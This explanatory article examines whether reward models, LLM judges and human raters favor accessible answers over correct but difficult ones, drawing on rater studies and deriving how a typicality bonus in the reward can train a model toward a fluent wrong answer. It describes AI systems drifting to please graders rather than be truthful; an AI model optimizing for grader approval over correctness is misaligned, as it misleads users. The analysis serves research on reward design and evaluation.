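# Do reward models penalize correct but difficult answers in favor of accessible ones?

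## How answers are graded, and what makes a correct answer difficult

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a question and an answer and scores the answer's quality with a single number. Developers use these scores to train AI chat systems. The system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human raters, language models prompted to act as judges, and answer keys also grade answers, both during training and when developers rank finished systems.

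Graders may mark down correct answers that are dense, technical, hedged or unusual, and favor fluent, familiar ones. If they do, a system trained on their scores will drift towards answers that are easy to read, true or not. Whether a grader has this bias depends on the kind of grader and on what makes the answer difficult.

### From human comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the standard method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and train a reward model on them. Last, they optimize the language model, called the policy in this step, against the reward model's scores.

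For each comparison, a rater sees a question with two answers and marks which is better, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only the choice. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. The rater may have preferred it because it was clearer, safer, or less wrong than the other. The data look the same whether both answers are right or both are wrong. An ordinary preference dataset therefore gives the reward model no direct way to separate a rater's preference for correct answers from a preference for answers that are easy to read.

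The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If A scores 1.2 points more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.30), so raters should pick A about 77% of the time. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the gap between scores. A score of 4.1 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another answer's score.

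Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1.2 in favor of A, the penalty is 0.26 if the rater chose A and 1.46 if the rater chose B. Over many similar pairs, the best-fitting gap is the one that reproduces how often raters chose each answer. If raters pick the more readable of two correct answers 62% of the time, that gap is ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5 points of reward in favor of the more readable answer.

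In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same small reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two preference datasets. They then compared how well it predicted the preference in a given pair of answers when that pair was in the training data and when it was not. The models memorized easy pairs, where the user's preference was strong. On unseen pairs, they relied on simple cues such as length and whether the answer complied with the request. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that an ideal reward model would instead memorize the contested comparisons and generalize to the obvious ones.

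In the final step, the policy writes several answers to each question and the reward model scores them. In one common version, the algorithm compares each score with the average of the others, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a frozen copy of itself. If there are two answers and their scores differ by 1.2 points, the update favors the higher-scoring answer and disfavors the other by the same amount, whether or not the lower-scoring answer is correct.

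Developers can sometimes do without a learned reward model. In mathematics and programming, they often check the final answer against a key or run the code, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For questions that can't be checked this way, some developers write a rubric listing criteria for that specific question and have a language model grade the answer against it.

### Judges that read and explain

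An LLM judge is a language model that receives grading instructions, the question and the answer, and writes a verdict. Its main attraction is its low price. Lambert puts the cost of a comparison at a dollar or more from a human and under a cent from an AI model.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described the setups still in use. A judge model can compare two answers and pick the better one or declare a tie, or it can score one answer alone. In either case, the developer may add a reference answer, a known correct solution to grade against. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring answers singly requires fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the developer changes the judge model.

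Showing a judge a reference answer can greatly reduce its errors. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then a leading model, pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. Asking it to reason step by step cut this to 6, and showing it a reference answer cut it to 3. In one elementary example, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately but still misjudged the answers because they misled it. The sample is tiny and the model is long superseded, but the example shows that a judge may fail to use knowledge it has.

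Their instructions for comparing answers also listed "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail" as factors for the judge to consider. Accuracy is one of six unweighted factors, so how much correctness to trade for the others is left to the judge.

Comparing two answers also measures something different from scoring each one alone. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) distinguishes win rate, how often a judge prefers one system's answers to another's, from accuracy, the share of a system's answers that are correct. A system can have a high win rate even when both systems are wrong.

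Judges and reward models are no longer clearly distinct. *IRPM* (2026) distinguishes scalar reward models, which output only a number, from generative ones, which also write an assessment. A generative reward model is in effect an LLM judge used in training.

### Three answers about a wing

The question of why a wing produces lift has a well-known false answer and true answers at several levels. Here are three of them.

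- The equal-transit answer: "The top of a wing is longer than the bottom. Air going over the top must hurry to meet the air from below at the back edge, and faster air has lower pressure, so the wing rises."
- The turning answer: "The wing turns the oncoming air downward, and the air pushes the wing upward in return."
- The circulation answer: "In steady, unseparated two-dimensional flow, lift per unit span is ρVΓ, where ρ is air density, V the flow speed and Γ the circulation around the wing section. The Kutta condition fixes Γ by requiring the flow to leave the trailing edge smoothly."

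The equal-transit answer is false, and Scientific American calls it the most common bad explanation for why air moves faster above a wing. According to NASA's teaching page *Equal Transit Theory Interactive*, the air going over the top reaches the back edge before the air it separated from at the front, not at the same time. Lift computed from the equal-transit assumption is much too low, and the theory cannot explain how paper airplanes fly, since their wings are flat sheets with equal top and bottom surfaces. But the air above a wing does move faster, and the pressure there is lower. NASA says the theory is appealing because many of its parts are correct. This also makes the answer hard to grade, because a sentence-by-sentence check finds several true statements along with the one false assumption.

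The turning answer follows NASA's *What is Lift?*, which uses Newton's third law to explain that when a wing turns the flow one way, lift acts the other way. The answer is true, but it leaves out how a wing turns air that it never touches and how pressure exerts the force on the wing.

The circulation answer uses the Kutta–Joukowski theorem, a standard result in aerodynamics. Circulation adds up the air's velocity along a closed loop around the wing. An engineer can use this answer to calculate lift, but most people who ask the question would get little from it.

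### Five things "difficult" can mean

An answer is difficult if it takes a lot of effort to follow or check, and accessible if its intended reader can follow it with little effort, whether or not it is correct. The circulation answer is difficult in several ways at once, so it would be unclear which one caused a low mark. The table changes the turning answer in one main way at a time.

| Source of difficulty | The turning answer, rewritten |
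|---|---|
| Unpredictable wording | "Down goes the air, shouldered aside by the wing; up, in payment, goes the wing." |
| Density or length | "Wing turns air down; air pushes wing up." |
| Technical vocabulary | "The airfoil deflects the freestream downward, and the normal component of the reaction is lift." |
| Expressed doubt | "I think the wing turns the oncoming air downward and the air pushes back, but I am not certain." |
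| Unusual or hard-to-verify reasoning | "The flow has a net circulation around the wing, and a stream exerts a sideways force on any body with circulation." |

Researchers measure how predictable a text's wording is by its typicality, the average log-probability that a language model assigns to its tokens (words or pieces of words). Raters tend to score typical text higher. Typicality is a property of the phrasing, and even a plain sentence can be atypical. Density and length share a row because both demand effort from the reader, but denser answers are usually shorter. Condensing an answer makes it shorter and harder to read, while padding makes it longer and often no clearer. A grader that prefers long answers could therefore mark down a dense answer just for being short.

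Expressed doubt differs from the other properties because it can change what the answer asserts. "I am not certain" suits an open question but not a settled one. Hard-to-verify reasoning also differs, because rewording may not make it easier to check.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found an effect of jargon that a single measure of "difficulty" would have hidden. Reward models favored the more technical version of an answer more often than people did, the opposite of a penalty on difficulty. The study used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one property, such as length, jargon or vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to add the property, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per property.

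The aim in such work is a matched pair, meaning two equally correct answers to one question that differ in one property. The turning and circulation answers are not a matched pair, because only the circulation answer gives a formula. A grader that ranks the circulation answer higher may be rewarding the formula.

### Three claims of rising seriousness

The suspicion about graders covers three separate claims. "Prefers" here means only that the grader scores one answer higher or picks it in a comparison.

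1. Between equally correct answers, the grader prefers the accessible one. It picks the turning answer over the circulation answer.
2. The grader prefers an accessible wrong answer to a difficult correct one. It picks the equal-transit answer over the circulation answer.
3. The grader rejects a difficult correct answer scored alone. It marks the circulation answer wrong with no rival in sight.

Claim 1 may not describe an error. The turning answer is better for a twelve-year-old, and a grader that knows who is asking should choose it. Claim 2 does describe an error, and it requires a much stronger bias. Suppose that correctness adds 1.7 points to an answer's reward and accessibility adds 0.5. The turning answer then beats the circulation answer by 0.5 points, and Bradley–Terry predicts that raters will choose it 62% of the time. The circulation answer still beats the equal-transit answer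 by 1.2 points, so raters should choose it 77% of the time, compared with 85% if accessibility earned no bonus. The accessibility bonus makes raters less likely to choose the correct answer, but it reverses the ranking only when it is larger than the correctness bonus, so evidence for claim 1 is not by itself evidence for claim 2.

Claim 3 applies only to graders that mark answers right or wrong, which include LLM judges that give verdicts, answer keys, and people. It doesn't apply to a bare Bradley–Terry score, which has no pass mark because only the differences between scores are meaningful. Marking a correct answer wrong is called false rejection, and marking a wrong answer correct is called false acceptance. Rejecting the circulation answer would not by itself prove that a grader favors accessible answers, because a harsh grader might reject the turning answer too. To distinguish harshness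 from a bias against difficult answers, a test must include both correct and wrong answers, with accessible and difficult examples of each.

### Bias and noise

Rating errors can be random (noise) or lean in one direction (bias). A tired rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button adds noise, which largely cancels out over enough comparisons. A rater who tends to choose whichever answer reads more smoothly adds bias, and with more comparisons the reward model learns that preference more accurately instead of averaging it out.

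When a grader marks answers right or wrong, its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) illustrates their effect with a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. If half of a system's answers are correct, this judge passes 60% of all the answers. If 90% are correct, it passes 84%. The judge therefore overstates accuracy for systems whose true accuracy is below 75% and understates it for those above.

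LLM judges can make far more errors in one direction than the other. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports on a judge that checked answers for required elements. It credited 10.4% of the elements that were absent and missed only 0.1% of those that were present, so it was lenient, and false rejections were rare on that task. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A judge with a low average error rate can therefore still be wrong often on a few items.

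For difficult answers, the concern is a judge whose errors depend on the answer's style. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) works through a comparison of two versions of a system. The new version is 2.0 percentage points better, with 65% of its answers correct, but the judge is three points less likely to recognize its correct answers than the old version's. The judge's ordinary errors shrink the gain to 1.7 points, and the lower recognition rate removes another 1.95 (3% of 65%), which leaves a measured loss of 0.25 points. If the new version's correct answers were more technical, a judge slightly worse at recognizing correct technical answers could produce this result, and adding more test questions would not fix it.

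Polling several judges does not necessarily help either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among copies of a judge were less accurate than they would have been if the copies' errors were independent, because the copies tended to err on the same items. Mixing judges from different model families did not by itself make the errors independent. Stronger judges showed less bias but were not free of it.

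Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high-noise and low-bias, and AI feedback is the reverse. Human data is low-bias only in comparison with AI feedback. He also lists flattery, verbosity and formatting among the tastes that models pick up from preference data, and he traces flattery in particular to the human raters.

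## What human raters prefer when they cannot check an answer

Raters who don't know a subject can't compare an answer with the facts, so they have to judge it by something else. Psychologists studied what that might be long before anyone rated chatbots. Their experiments suggest that people tend to believe text they can take in easily, but that material they don't understand can also impress them.

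### Easy text and impressive text

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easier or harder to read against the background. The color was unrelated to whether a statement was true, but people judged the more legible statements true more often than chance and the less legible ones true at about chance.

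Vocabulary can have a similar effect. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (2006), Oppenheimer replaced words in essays by applicants to a graduate program with the longest synonyms in a thesaurus, and readers became less willing to admit the applicants. Clumsy substitutions might have spoiled the prose, so he also simplified a dissertation abstract. Readers thought the writer of the simpler version was more intelligent.

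Researchers who study popular science call this the easiness effect. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy*, Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017) gave lay readers real articles written either for the public or for experts. Readers agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgment of those claims. This confidence matters for grading because a confident rater has less reason to look anything up.

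Adding something obscure to a text can have the opposite effect. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) asked people to rate good and bad explanations of psychological findings on a scale from −3 to +3. Some versions included a remark about the brain that was irrelevant to the argument. Among readers without training, the remark raised the average rating of bad explanations from −0.73 to 0.16, which was still well below the 0.86 for good explanations without it. Good explanations rose only to 0.90 with the remark. It did not make bad explanations more convincing to neuroscience experts.

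In *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012), Eriksson gave 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers. He added to one abstract a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper. Readers tended to rate the abstract with the meaningless equation higher, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

The two sets of results are compatible if the effect depends on how much of the text becomes harder. Oppenheimer's long words slowed readers down throughout. A reader can skip an irrelevant equation, follow the rest and still credit the author with knowing more. By that reasoning, a lay reader might like the turning answer about the wing even better with the lift formula added, but might dislike the circulation answer because there is little else in it they could follow. None of these experiments tested that. The preference for jargon that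 Bharadwaj and colleagues found in reward models looks more like the effect of the equation than that of the long words.

### Factual errors against brevity and bad grammar

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) studied how raters of AI answers trade correctness against style, using answers with deliberate flaws. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways and edited the results by hand. Some answers were correct, some contained minor or major factual errors, and some read as if a learner of English had written them. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One answer with major errors, about coping with stress, recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

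Wu and Aji had 377 crowd workers compare the answers in pairs. A second group of 20 people with master's degrees judged a sample, as did two language models, GPT-4 and Claude-1. Wu and Aji converted the verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, in which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, counting a tie as half a win. The table shows how many points each flaw lowered an answer's rating, compared with the correct 100-word answer.

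| Flaw | Crowd | Degree holders | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length, still correct | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| Frequent grammatical mistakes, still correct | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |
| About three minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| About three major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |

Only the order of the ratings can be compared across columns, because people declared more ties than the models did and ties pull ratings together. Among the crowd, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating nearly twice as much as adding three major errors did. By the Elo formula, the full-length answer with major errors has an expected score of 58% against the short correct one. The degree holders preferred the short correct answer, which has an expected score of 69% in their ratings. The crowd rated major errors only 10 points above bad grammar, which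 is close to a tie. Both LLM judges penalized bad grammar more than major errors.

The crowd may have missed the errors rather than valued detail above truth. When Wu and Aji had the raters judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, the crowd still rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955, practically the same. Asking about accuracy did not make these raters check it, although they needed no special training to doubt Floga. The same change did help GPT-4, which rated the correct but ungrammatical answers at 1018 for accuracy and those with major errors at 794, reversing its earlier order.

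This is fairly direct evidence that lay raters sometimes prefer a polished wrong answer to a less polished correct one. It is much weaker evidence about technical answers, because Wu and Aji left out questions on mathematics, coding and numerical estimation, which raters would need expertise to judge. Their "experts" had degrees but were not specialists in the questions, and they made 200 comparisons, or about three for each pairing of answer types. The penalty for brevity may also be partly fair, since a 50-word answer may contain less information than a 100-word one.

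### How much of an answer raters read

Wu and Aji made crowd workers wait 20 seconds before voting, but that doesn't guarantee that they read both answers. To find out what raters look at, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (*Tracing How Annotators Think*, 2025) blurred the text so that raters had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. The researchers recruited 300 people online to judge 1,000 pairs of answers from an older dataset of helpfulness comparisons, and three people judged each pair.

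Raters paused long enough to count as reading on 55% of the words in the answers. The real share is higher, since people barely pause on words like "the". Raters read the beginning of an answer closely and skipped more as it went on, especially in the answer they rejected. Answers averaged about 136 words, and on average raters skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one.

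An answer that builds up to its conclusion, or keeps a necessary exception for the last sentence, could suffer when raters stop reading early. The equal-transit answer about the wing has an advantage here because its appealing but false premise comes first. Still, de Langis and colleagues suspect that raters often stop early because they have already recognized the worse answer. They did not record which answers were correct, so they cannot tell from their data whether raters had read enough to judge well.

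They also found that raters who disagreed with each other had covered 57% of the text, compared with 58% for raters who agreed. They take this as a sign that skimming need not harm the quality of the ratings. This evidence is weak if raters tend to skip the same endings, because they would then agree on the same mistakes. Agreement was also low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

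### Ratings without a stable preference

Some disagreement between raters arises because individual raters score inconsistently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for raters who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once in two public datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot replies, 20% of the near-duplicate pairs received scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%, though the pairs were less alike.

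They then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given clearly different scores to an identical reply from the same model. They classed 25 of these, or 57%, as non-attitudes, a term from survey research for answers that people give without holding any opinion. One rater had scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

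The 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The classification depends partly on the content, since a case counts as a non-attitude when the material gives no plausible basis for a preference. Greetings therefore fall into this class almost by definition.

The constructed preferences matter more for difficult answers. In PluriHarms, one rater scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100 for harm and an equivalent request in different technical words at 0. Among the equivalent pairs, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. If wording alone can change a judgment this much, raters may also judge a technical answer by its surface features when they can't follow it. But Ghafouri and colleagues tested judgments of harm, not correctness, and they grant that raters probably do have stable preferences when two answers clearly differ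 in quality.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters' scores were biased as well as noisy. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. No one has tested whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be better.

### What specialists choose

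People who know a subject well need surface cues less, and specialists' preferences look different from those of Wu and Aji's crowd. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026), sixteen professors of contract law compared short answers to 40 typical student questions without knowing who had written them. The answers came from their colleagues and from two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. The professors made 2,918 comparisons, including some between the two systems. When they compared an AI answer with a human one, they preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall, and the lowest individual rate was 56%.

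In the professors' comparisons, longer answers won more often, and so did answers that were harder to read by the Flesch reading-ease score, which is based on word and sentence length. These are correlations, and a legal answer may be harder to read because it contains more law. When Salinas and colleagues predicted the outcomes from length, clarity and other features of the writing, the AI answers won even more often than predicted, so content probably played a part.

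The comparison was somewhat unfair to the humans, who spent about three minutes on each answer and did no research. The professors flagged 12% of the human answers as harmful to a student's learning, against 3.5% of the AI answers, so the winning answers may have been both harder to read and better. The professors picked the answer they would rather give to a student, and nobody marked the answers right or wrong. The result is evidence against specialists generally preferring accessible prose, but it cannot show how often they would reject a correct answer for being difficult.

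Scientists describe similar priorities. On *SciArena* (2025), a website run by the research institute Ai2, researchers voted between two anonymous AI answers to questions about the scientific literature. By the time it closed in July 2026, users had left 985 explanations of their votes. They mentioned citation quality in 23.4% of them, completeness and depth (including technical specificity) in 19.1%, and structure and readability in 13.2%.

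Factual accuracy came up in only 5.0%. Researchers may still have cared about it, since voters can mention only the errors they notice, and strong models may have made few obvious ones. Citations can partly substitute for checking the facts. A reader can look them up without knowing the answer, but can also give credit for them without looking. Stated reasons may also differ from real ones.

Trained specialists can at least be consistent. In the first months of the project, Ai2 collected votes from 102 researchers who each had at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. Their agreement with their own earlier votes was 0.91 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their agreement with each other was 0.76. In Wu and Aji, the kappa between the crowd and the degree holders was 0.08. The tasks differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect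 of expertise, but human graders can clearly do better than a low-agreement crowd.

### Where specialists and AI judges part

On some tasks, an LLM judge grades like a specialist, as one might expect from a judge that knows more than most lay raters and doesn't get tired. Salinas and colleagues found that one model, Llama-4 Maverick, predicted the majority vote of the law professors about as well as the most typical professor did.

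*Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* (2026) describes a case where the two diverged. It tested AI analyses of document collections in machine learning, hand surgery and defense policy. One version of the system followed prescribed steps, such as identifying hidden assumptions and looking for what was missing. The other wrote its analysis in a single pass. Judges built on Claude Opus 4.6 favored the structured version by 15.6% to 32.0%, depending on the domain, and judges from two other model families also favored it.

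Four specialists compared the two versions without knowing which was which. Two preferred the single-pass version because it was more concrete and more careful with facts, one preferred the structured version for its depth, and one saw no meaningful difference. The AI judges had most admired how the structured version brought out assumptions, but the specialists who preferred the single-pass version thought those assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field.

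A split among four readers proves little, but the reasons suggest that a judge that rewards spelled-out assumptions would mark down specialists' writing even when everything in it is correct. Specialists leave out what other specialists already know, which is partly why outsiders find their writing hard. In simple comparisons without a rubric, models still picked the structured version 96.2% of the time.

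Raters' preferences may also depend on how well they know the exact topic. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared specialists' rankings of long AI-written reports on computer science with an LLM judge's scores. The judge agreed with the specialists' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs when the specialists chose existing questions close to their field, but on 57.3% when they wrote questions about their own research topics. Hwang and colleagues conclude that an LLM judge resembles someone who knows the general field more than someone who knows the topic intimately.

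The evidence for that is weak. The two figures come from 60 and 75 pairs, ranked by four and five people respectively. Even if all the pairs were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 8 points, as large as the difference. The questions and one of the systems that wrote the reports also differed between the two conditions. The trend was reversed on one criterion, where the judge agreed with specialists about which paragraphs were irrelevant more often on the specialists' own topics (54.7%) than on other topics (43.3%).

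In a follow-up, Hwang and colleagues showed the specialists cases where the judge had disagreed with them about relevance, along with the judge's reasons. Specialists switched to the judge's answer more often on questions that were only near their field than on their own topics, where they more often called the disagreement a matter of taste. Developers often use human ratings to check whether an LLM judge is reliable. If people defer to the judge when they know less about the subject, this check is weakest on difficult answers, where it is most needed.

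### Expert questions on a public leaderboard

Many more votes come from Arena (formerly LMArena), a public website where visitors ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. Arena has published a separate ranking for expert-level questions since November 2025. In its *Studying the Frontier*, which uses votes up to December 1, 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 points and Grok 4.1 scored 1465 in the general ranking. On expert questions, Opus scored 1545 and Grok scored 1440. By the Elo formula, Opus's expected score against Grok is 49% in the general ranking and 65% on expert questions.

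Those figures include a statistical adjustment that Arena introduced in 2024 to separate the effect of length and formatting from that of content. When Arena introduced it, two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, fell below most of the leading models, and several larger models rose. General voters had evidently been rewarding presentation. The gap between Opus and Grok on expert questions therefore can't exist just because one of them writes longer or more heavily formatted answers.

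Models that reason at length before answering also did relatively better on expert questions, where their median score rose by 15 points while the other models' median fell by 9. Scores were also more spread out on expert questions. With equal numbers of votes, the top 30 models spanned 84 points on expert questions and 56 on all questions, according to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*.

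The expert and overall rankings still differed in 2026, when Arena's *March 2026* (2026) placed Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max Preview tenth on expert questions and fifteenth overall. In the general ranking that Arena (2026) published on November 22, only 26 points separated first place from tenth, so voters would be expected to prefer the leader to the tenth-placed model 54% of the time.

Arena's expert ranking may not reflect the taste of experts, because Arena does not verify who is voting. A language model reads each question and tags the ones that seem to come from an expert, about 5.5% of the total. One of LMArena's examples is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it is used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. A student could have typed it because they didn't understand the proof, and would then have been voting on explanations of it. Harder questions also give weaker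 models more chances to be wrong, so a model could rise in the expert ranking by getting more of them right, even if the voters there have the same tastes as everyone else.

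## Preference for predictable wording

Unpredictable wording is the easiest of the five kinds of difficulty to measure, because a language model can score any text for it automatically. Researchers have used such scores to test human raters, reward models and LLM judges. Many of these graders prefer predictable answers, but this may partly reflect a preference for better answers, and few studies have compared the effect of predictability with that of correctness.

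### Measuring predictability

As a language model reads an answer, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Typicality, also called per-token log-likelihood, averages the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually followed. Many studies report perplexity instead, which is the same quantity on another scale:

typicality = (1/T) × Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

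perplexity = e^(−typicality)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and typicality is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms of probability. An answer with four tokens, whose probabilities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, has a typicality of −0.87 and a perplexity of 2.4. If the last token's probability were 0.01 instead, typicality would fall to −1.84 and perplexity would rise to 6.3. A perplexity of 6.3 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among six equally likely tokens at each step.

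The score depends on which model computes it and on what text the model is given first. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, describe a one-word story, "Silence", that scored 6.2 nats of surprise per token because the model had been given no information about the topic. This missing context alone makes short answers look unpredictable unless the researchers put the question before the answer.

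Text that a language model can predict well isn't always easy for a person to understand. The lift formula ρVΓ appears in aerodynamics textbooks, so a model may predict it well even though most readers can't follow it. "Down goes the air, shouldered aside by the wing" is easier to follow, but its wording is much more unusual.

### A bonus for typical answers

Chatbots often give nearly the same answer every time someone asks them an open question, such as a request for a joke about coffee. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace this partly to the people who rate answers. People tend to like text that they can process fluently, so raters may add a little to the score of any answer that sounds familiar. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

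r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

where x is the question and y the answer. The term r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is the language model before preference training, and ε is noise that depends only on the question. The weight α says how much reward an answer gains from being typical. If α is zero, raters don't care about typicality.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers to a question had the same correctness rating, and used the difference in typicality to predict which answer was rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using the Llama 3.1 405B base model to measure typicality and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5, with a standard error of 0.07 in both cases.

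The preference for typical answers is clear but moderate. An answer that is one nat per token more typical gains about 0.6 points of reward, but most pairs differ by less than that. The standard deviation of the difference was about 0.6 nats per token, and an answer more typical than the other by that amount has a 59% or 60% chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

The effect also appeared when Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and included the difference in correctness as a second predictor, which gave an α of 0.46 or 0.49. They then used five smaller models to measure typicality in 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more typical one in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This second comparison did not control for correctness, and the labels in one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4 rather than people.

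The HelpSteer result supports the claim that graders prefer the more accessible of two equally correct answers, if predictable wording counts as accessible. Even then, the support is limited, because two answers with the same correctness rating may be equally wrong, or a rater may have missed an error in one of them. Helpfulness also covers more than correctness. If typical answers tend to be clearer or more complete, raters could have rated them higher for good reasons, and α would include that effect.

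The result does not show that raters would prefer an accessible wrong answer to a difficult correct one, because pairs with equal correctness ratings contain no information about the bonus for correctness. The regression on all pairs estimates that bonus, but Zhang and colleagues report only the weight on typicality. With both weights, one could calculate how many nats of typicality offset one step on the correctness scale.

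### How training sharpens the preference

A modest bonus in the reward can become a strong preference in the trained model. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. This objective has an exact solution. Multiply each answer's starting probability π_ref by e^(r/β), then divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and this new distribution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is

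π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z

Zhang and colleagues substitute their reward into this formula. The noise term is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels. The typicality term contributes e^((α/β) log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β, and this combines with the π_ref already there:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes the exponent γ greater than 1, which raises the share of answers that were already likely. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. If two equally good answers start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, their odds go from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, so the more likely one ends up with 94%. Without the typicality bonus they would stay at 60% and 40%, because equal rewards leave their odds unchanged. A smaller β, which lets the policy move further from its starting point, makes the sharpening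 stronger.

### When the typical answer is wrong

Zhang and colleagues apply their formula to questions with many equally good answers, where a typicality bonus reduces variety but not accuracy. The formula also applies when the typical answer is false. The equal-transit answer about the wing is a plausible example, because it is so widespread that a language model may well be more likely to give it than the circulation answer.

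Let p_wrong and p_correct be the two answers' probabilities under the starting model, and let Δ be the correct answer's advantage in r_true. The wrong answer's typicality bonus exceeds the correct answer's by α log(p_wrong/p_correct). The reward therefore prefers the wrong answer if

Δ < α log(p_wrong/p_correct)

The trained policy has a stricter condition, because the KL penalty also holds it near a starting model that favored the wrong answer. Dividing the formula for π* for one answer by the formula for the other shows that the policy favors the correct answer only if

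Δ > (α + β) log(p_wrong/p_correct)

Suppose the starting model is ten times more likely to give the wrong answer than the correct one, so the correct answer has 9% of their combined probability. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.31 and 1.54 points of reward. The table shows what happens below, between and above them.

| True advantage of the correct answer (Δ) | Reward of the correct answer minus reward of the wrong one | Correct answer's share after training |
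|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.31 | 0.4% |
| 1.4 | +0.09 | 19% |
| 1.7 | +0.39 | 83% |

In the top row, training makes the model less truthful, even though the correct answer is actually a full point better. In the middle row, the reward ranks the answers correctly and training helps, but the model still gives the wrong answer about four times out of five. Without a typicality bonus, the model would give the correct answer more than 99.9% of the time in all three rows.

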